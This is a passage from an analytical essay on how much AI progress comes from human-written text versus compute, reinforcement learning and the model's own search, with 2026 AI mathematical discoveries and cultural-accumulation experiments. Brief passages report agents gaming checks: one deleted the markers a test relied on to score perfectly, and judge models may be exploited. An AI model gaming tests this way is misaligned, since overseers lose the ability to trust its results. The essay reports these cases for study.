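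| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both o1 and o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same prediction loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for much of the difference, and it can improve a model a great deal without making it better at predicting what people wrote.

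Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It warned that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

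This weakens the claim that inherited text explains everything, but not the claim that it was necessary. Every model in the table was trained on an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning began. A model already trained on Python code and millions of examples of people fixing bugs will produce a working program often enough for rewards to be useful. One that starts from random parameters might produce gibberish for a very long time. The table includes no model of that kind, so it can't show how much compute was saved by training on human text first.

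METR's philosophy task is some evidence against the view that text is sufficient. Philosophers write down nearly everything they do, including their objections to one another, and models have been trained on a great deal of it. If a good written record were enough, scoring arguments should be one of the tasks models do best. But this is only one task, and its human scorers may have disagreed about what makes a good argument.

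### How much algorithmic progress is really better text?

Part of the threefold yearly gain may come from better text, since better reading material can save compute as well as better mathematics can.

Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of training recipes and training data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 1e19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The later ones drew on the whole web, with trained classifiers picking out the most useful pages.

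Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of 44, or about 1.9-fold a year, which is well below threefold. The two gains were mostly independent, so new text helped old models about as much as it helped new ones. On a log scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the total reduction.

Whether developers have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP depends on whether gains from better text count in the conversion. Cotra held methods at their 2020 level but not data, so on a strict reading, those gains shouldn't count. If two thirds of the 729-fold gain came from text, text contributed a factor of about 75 and methods about 10. Counting only methods converts 1e26 FLOP to 1e27, which is below the median, while counting the full gain gives a total above it. Even at the sixfold rate, methods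 would contribute a factor of only about 40, for a total of 4e27.

I would not lean hard on the two-thirds share, someone at a frontier company might reply, and they would have good reasons.

Patel and Han themselves think that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text along with the good. Most of their benchmarks are multiple-choice questions, on which a model probably scores higher if its training data included the right pages. Some improvements in method also show up only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design that reduces the compute needed by 10% at 1e20 FLOP might reduce it by a factor of four at 1e25 FLOP. An experiment at 1e19 FLOP would miss nearly all of that reduction.

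Some progress belongs in both categories. The online guide *Scaling Laws* describes how developers in 2020 and 2021 built ever larger models but trained nearly all of them on roughly 300 billion tokens, as the best-known study of the time seemed to recommend. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and concluded that developers should have increased the amount of training text along with the number of parameters. Forecasters rightly count this as an algorithmic discovery, but applying it meant training models on more text.

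### Learning from stronger models

Distillation from a stronger model can also save compute. Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, Kaplan's figure for Opus 4.8 may leave out the compute Anthropic used to train Mythos 5.

Leaving out the teacher's training compute has a small effect on the FLOP estimate, but it matters more for explaining the result. If the student used 1e26 FLOP and the teacher 3e26, counting both gives 4e26, which is about 0.6 orders of magnitude more than the student alone. When a model trained with little compute learned from one trained with much more, it is weak evidence that a developer could have reached the same ability with little compute the first time. Some of what looks like a better algorithm may be ability the student learned from the teacher, which itself learned from people's writing and from practice.

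Nobody outside the companies knows how large this effect is. Patel and Han didn't test text written by models, although they assume the leading laboratories use a lot of it.

### What could separate the explanations

The most useful next step would be to repeat Patel and Han's experiment with far more compute and with model-written text as a separate variable. The cultural explanation would look much stronger if data still supplied two thirds of the gain at 1e23 FLOP, but if that share fell steadily as the runs grew, most of the gain would be due to better methods.

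Companies could help with a simpler experiment. Davidson asks them to train a model using their newest algorithms and the previous year's compute, then publish its performance. In his hypothetical example, a 2026 model trained with 3e25 FLOP matches a model trained with 1e26 FLOP using 2025 algorithms, a gain of about three. With only 1e25 FLOP, the new algorithms match the old ones at 2.5e25, a gain of 2.5. The difference between the two gains shows how much of the measured progress depends on larger training runs. To separate the effect of the training text from that of the method, a company would also have to hold the text fixed and report how much of it came from stronger models.

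Removing a subject from the training text would test inheritance more directly. A developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with all the available writing on chess, for example, and one with none, then let the second play until it caught up. The extra compute would measure the value of the writing. Chess is easy to rediscover, for the same reasons as Go, so the developer would need to repeat the experiment with subjects where feedback is slower. Filtering would also be difficult, because writing about other subjects can contain knowledge of the one being removed.

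None of these experiments would show whether forecasters have overestimated how much computation the brain performs, because training runs provide no information about neurons. If a neuroscientist showed that 1e13 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain, the lifetime anchor would fall a hundredfold, but the amount of compute AI companies have used would be unchanged.

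## What would it cost an AI to go beyond what humans have written?

Training on human text teaches a model what people already knew. To discover anything new, the model has to search on its own, and the figures for training runs don't show how much compute that search takes.

### The culture overhang

According to the culture overhang argument, people shaped the record that models learn from by keeping, over many generations, the ideas they could learn, pass on and recombine, and dropping many others. Textbooks and notation are therefore unusually easy to learn from, and AI models get the same benefit if they learn in roughly the way people do. This record is an "overhang", an unused stock that lets the first system able to draw on it advance quickly. On this argument, AI should rise fast to the edge of human knowledge, make the easy discoveries just past it, and then slow down, because no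 one has yet put what lies further out into a form that is easy to learn.

*Limits to Learning* argues that imitation is a faster way to learn than trial and error. A learner who has copied everything available has to fall back on trial and error, and most new ideas fail. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go experience within days by playing against itself, but the essay treats it as an exception because data is harder to get in the rest of the world.

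Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same overhang, that progress at the frontier of knowledge could speed up before it slows down. GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet but made little use of it. A model that could tell good ideas from bad might suddenly use far more of its training data, including papers that no single person had ever studied together. Many discoveries may be possible by combining existing papers.

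Cannell thinks the gain from inheriting a whole population's experience happens only once. A language model makes the same leap our ancestors made by learning from the human record, and no other record of that size exists for it to learn from. He concludes that AGI won't repeat the human leap, and he expects later gains to come mostly from raw speed.

He is probably right about the jump, but the pool of experience can keep growing afterwards if somebody pays for the growth. Doubling the whole pool would take another 1e35 FLOP at the brain's rate. Advancing one subject takes much less. Suppose 10,000 mathematicians each spend 2,000 hours a year on research:

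1e4 people × 7.2e6 seconds × 1e15 FLOP/s ≈ 7e25 FLOP

That is less than the compute used in a single training run of 1e26 FLOP. If an AI thinks about as efficiently as these mathematicians, and progress in the subject requires only thought, a developer could have enough compute to match a year of the whole field's search.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

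In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI hadn't trained the general-purpose model specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem in a collection of Erdős's questions. OpenAI later measured how often its models succeed with different amounts of compute, but the text of the announcement gives no FLOP figure.

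The proof relies heavily on earlier human work. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, trace its crucial ideas to three groups of number theorists. We can describe Erdős's grid using the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced them with larger, related number systems. Each system has a degree, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. The model used a fixed set of primes and took the new step of letting the degree grow without limit. Number theorists had already proved that suitable systems exist.

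Sawin explains that people had missed it because generalising Erdős's method in the obvious way to any one of these number systems just gives his old bound again, so nothing in the calculation suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and had thought of raising the degree, but he considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Most others believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if the experts who wrote the *Remarks* had met to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof, but nobody had a particular reason to call such a meeting.

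This fits the prediction that there are easy discoveries just past the edge of what humans have written. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring how far past that edge a proof lies by counting the bits in the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. The hint "Look for a counterexample" counts as about one bit, or somewhat more when everyone expects a proof. He thinks the list for this result is fairly short, and guesses that a celebrated human proof about a related problem would need considerably more bits.

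His measure also gives a rough idea of compute. Without the hints, a searcher can try every possible list of hints, and each extra bit doubles the number of lists. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs 2e17 FLOP for an attempt of 100,000 tokens. Trying every ten-bit list would take 2e20 FLOP, and trying every thirty-bit list would take 2e26, twice as much as a large training run. The model size and the length of an attempt are invented, and a good mathematician doesn't guess blindly, but the doubling shows how the compute needed for search could grow quite suddenly. Gowers doesn't expect AI to stall there. He bets that it will soon solve problems that people can't explain away as easier than they looked.

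The new result soon inspired four mathematicians to disprove the sum-product conjecture for the real numbers, which held that in any large finite set, either the sums of pairs or the products of pairs must be nearly all different. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) then showed that a model already on sale before the human proof could have found a disproof unaided. The paper excludes an earlier attempt in which the prompt contained a large hint, in Gowers's sense, namely the unit distance proof and an instruction to use the same approach.

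### The invariant subspace problem

When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace of the rotation, because the rotation sends every point on the axis to a point on the axis. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, like ordinary space) has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the single point zero.

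In December an internal Claude model at Anthropic proved that the answer is no by building an operator with no such subspace. Antipov's Russian news report, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026), says the argument takes five pages. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which passed three proof checkers.

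Here too, people had already built counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. Those operators don't automatically carry over to a Hilbert space, so Claude's construction is a real advance. But people had posed the question, developed the language for answering it and solved a closely related case.

### What the searches cost

Three other results from 2026 come with some information about the compute used. In one, Claude raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to lie on a certain line from 41.6%, the previous record, to 67.2%. Anthropic reports that Claude did this by combining two recent lines of work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri, and that the search took two sessions and 31 million output tokens. For a model using a trillion parameters per token, that is about 6e19 FLOP, or 17 hours of one brain's computation. The compute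 Claude used to read its own notes and source papers would add to this.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that another Claude model found better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, a digital signature scheme called HAWK and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. According to Willison (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 at the prices customers pay, and people intervened mainly to encourage the model to keep going. That money would buy about 1.5e23 FLOP at the 2025 price of about $200,000 for 3e23 FLOP.

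The largest search was OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its agents proved that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked at once, shared what they found and reached the result in about 88 hours. They then took 17 hours to write and check a formal proof. Across all the agents, the 88-hour search adds up to about a century of agent time. If each agent produced 100 tokens a second with a trillion-parameter model, the search took about 6e23 FLOP.

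| Result | Published cost | Rough compute (FLOP) | Share of a 1e26 FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function | 31 million output tokens | 6e19 | Less than a millionth |
| Attacks on HAWK and AES | 60 hours, about $100,000 | 1.5e23 | 0.15% |
| Navier–Stokes equations | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 6e23 | 0.6% |

The FLOP figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, since the companies haven't said how large these models are. The figures also leave out failed attempts. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, notes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on lists of problems, some of which it solved. If the zeta result had come after a thousand failed attempts that each used as much compute, the total would still be only 6e22 FLOP.

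So an AI does need compute for its own search beyond what humans already know, but in these cases it needed little compared with the compute it took to get that far. The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in mathematics either. Between the unit distance and invariant subspace results, an AI also refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from 1939, with a single counterexample, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports. A defender of the overhang argument can reply that these were all still easy problems, and that there were more of them than anyone thought. That may be true, but then a forecaster can't use the argument to predict when the slowdown will come.

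### Practice as new experience

Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its attempt at a problem passes a check, which makes similar attempts more likely. These attempts are new experience that no person wrote, and a developer can produce more of them until the problems or compute run out.

The compute an AI needs to go beyond what humans have written depends on how often its attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it needs about a thousand attempts to produce a success that training can reinforce, and at one in a billion it needs a million times as much compute. Training on human text makes practice feasible by raising the initial success rate. Each round of practice can raise the rate further, which makes it practical to attempt problems that were previously too hard.

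Mathematics suits this well because a computer can check a formal proof with little compute, however long the search for it took. A search can also use checks without changing the model's parameters. *Stellar Colosseum* (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs many copies of a model on one research problem. The copies propose strategies, criticize one another's proposals and merge what survives. When a proof fails, the system passes the draft and the objections into the next attempt, and keeps reusable results in a shared directory.

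The system solved 218 of 222 competition problems with programs that it could run and test. It scored 71.0% on research-level theorems from computer science conferences. The two sets differ in difficulty, so we can't attribute the gap to checking alone. But Lin and colleagues warn that reviewers who find no fault in a proof written in ordinary language may just have been weak. Wood similarly worries that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

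Outside mathematics and programming, checking an AI's work often means relying on a person's opinion or waiting years for an outcome. If doctors need five years to see whether a treatment works, a developer must wait that long too, however much compute it has. Running more trials at once helps only if there are enough patients. A judge model trained on doctors' ratings could provide feedback sooner, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

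AI agents have already gamed crude checks. Lo and Zhao describe an experiment in which agents rewrote their own code and kept the versions that scored best. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by deleting the markers that the test relied on. More practice at gaming a test uses compute without adding any knowledge.

### Can AIs build a culture of their own?

If AIs can keep what works and teach it, as people do, later models could start from earlier models' discoveries, and developers would need to spend compute on each discovery only once.

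*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small reinforcement-learning agents. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation in the same environment. The chance that the older agent was visible fell steadily to zero over the new agent's life, so the new agent eventually had to work alone. The agents received no reward for imitation. Depending on the task, they had to memorise a sequence of digits, visit goals in the right order on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only a few squares, or find a short route through cities whose positions they couldn't fully see.

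The researchers used two kinds of generation. In one, the network's parameters stayed fixed and each agent learned a new task through its short-term memory, which started empty. In the other, each generation trained a new network from random parameters. In both, later generations did better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. On the digit task with newly trained networks, agents did better after one handover than an agent trained for the length of five generations.

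The long-lived agents did worse because they got stuck early in a mediocre habit, whereas a newcomer could copy the useful part of its teacher's behaviour and explore afresh. Agents learned nothing from an expert that was too random, but when they practised learning from one that was too accurate, they came to depend on it and accumulated less.

This suggests that generations can make better use of a fixed amount of experience, at least on small tasks. The comparison slightly favors the generations because it counts one agent's experience per generation, while several learned in parallel and only the best became a teacher. Accumulation also stalled in some settings, such as the route-finding task with newly trained networks, where the agents improved little after the first two generations.

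Later experiments used written messages. In *Language and Experience* (2025), each agent played a video game and left advice for its successor, for ten generations in each of ten games. Scores generally rose wherever the first generation hadn't already mastered the game. In two games they sometimes fell, partly because a message might describe only one of two good strategies and steer later players away from the other.

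*TerraLingua* (2026) put agents built from language models into a shared world where they could make lasting artifacts. Culture accumulated when agents repeatedly reused and extended one another's artifacts. When they could pass ideas on only through messages, the chains of ideas building on earlier ones stayed short and broken, no matter how many artifacts the agents produced. The difference that lasting artifacts made resembles the one that writing made for people.

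Language-model agents have already learned from human culture, so these worlds can't show what AIs would develop without it. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) avoids this problem by training populations of agents without any human language. It studies how shared conventions of communication arise, and these are far less advanced than algebra.

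In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) started further back and tried to evolve the agents as well. Their simulated world has land that produces food, agents that must eat to survive, and robots that the agents can program. A parent copies its neural network to its child with small random changes. The researchers skipped the evolution of eyes and limbs because they assumed reasoning doesn't depend on it.

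One simulation ran 128 agents and 32 robots for 65,536 time steps on a single Nvidia A100 chip. Even a month of that chip at full speed would be less than 1e21 FLOP, a thousandth of the compute in a human lifetime. The agents made diagonal strips of fertile land and travelled along them, and the robots helped raise food production. The agents also became more sensitive to one another's messages. Later the strips collapsed and energy use fell. In runs with 256 agents, the population boomed and crashed as it exhausted its main food source.

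Lu and colleagues proved that the robots could in principle carry out any computation, but the agents used them only for simple farming. And since each child inherits its parent's network, much of the farming may be instinct, with little or no culture involved. The experiment shows that crude forms of these behaviours can appear with very little compute, but it gives no basis for estimating how much compute mathematics would take.

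### Selection, inheritance and search

Lo and Zhao's paper compares three ways a population of AIs could improve. In their mathematical model, the environment changes and the population's old behaviour no longer suits it. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way. Under selection alone, the others never change, and the population adapts only as that individual's descendants take over. Under inherited learning, the others also close 10% of the remaining gap between their behaviour and the best in each generation, and pass the improvement on. With search added, each generation first tries one or more variants of its behaviour and keeps the best. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

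The paper gives the number of generations each needs to remove 99% of the growth lost to bad behaviour. To compare costs, suppose that a round of learning and a variant each cost one unit:

| How the population improves | Generations | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 | No learning or search to pay for |
| Inherited learning | 22 | 22 |
| Inherited learning and one variant | 6.2 | 12 |
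| Inherited learning and two variants | 4.9 | 15 |
| Inherited learning and ten variants | 3.9 | 43 |

Using ten variants is fastest, but it takes more than three times as much compute as using one. A developer with plenty of chips and little time would still choose ten, much as OpenAI ran 10,000 agents at once.

The ranking supports Pope's view that passing on what a learner has found beats selecting among fixed learners. The result depends on the inputs, and if learning closed less than about 8% of the gap in each generation, selection would be faster in the long run. The model also gives the population a fixed target and assumes that every lesson and variant moves towards it. Real discovery is harder, because nobody knows in advance which direction is right.

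Lo and Zhao examine what happens when the evaluator has the wrong target. The searching agents approach the wrong behaviour as quickly as they would the right one, and their scores keep improving. Trying more variants gets them there sooner but doesn't change the final error. The population recovers only because selection still depends on real outcomes and favours the few individuals who behaved correctly from the start. If the wrong target is close to the right one, recovery can take a very long time.
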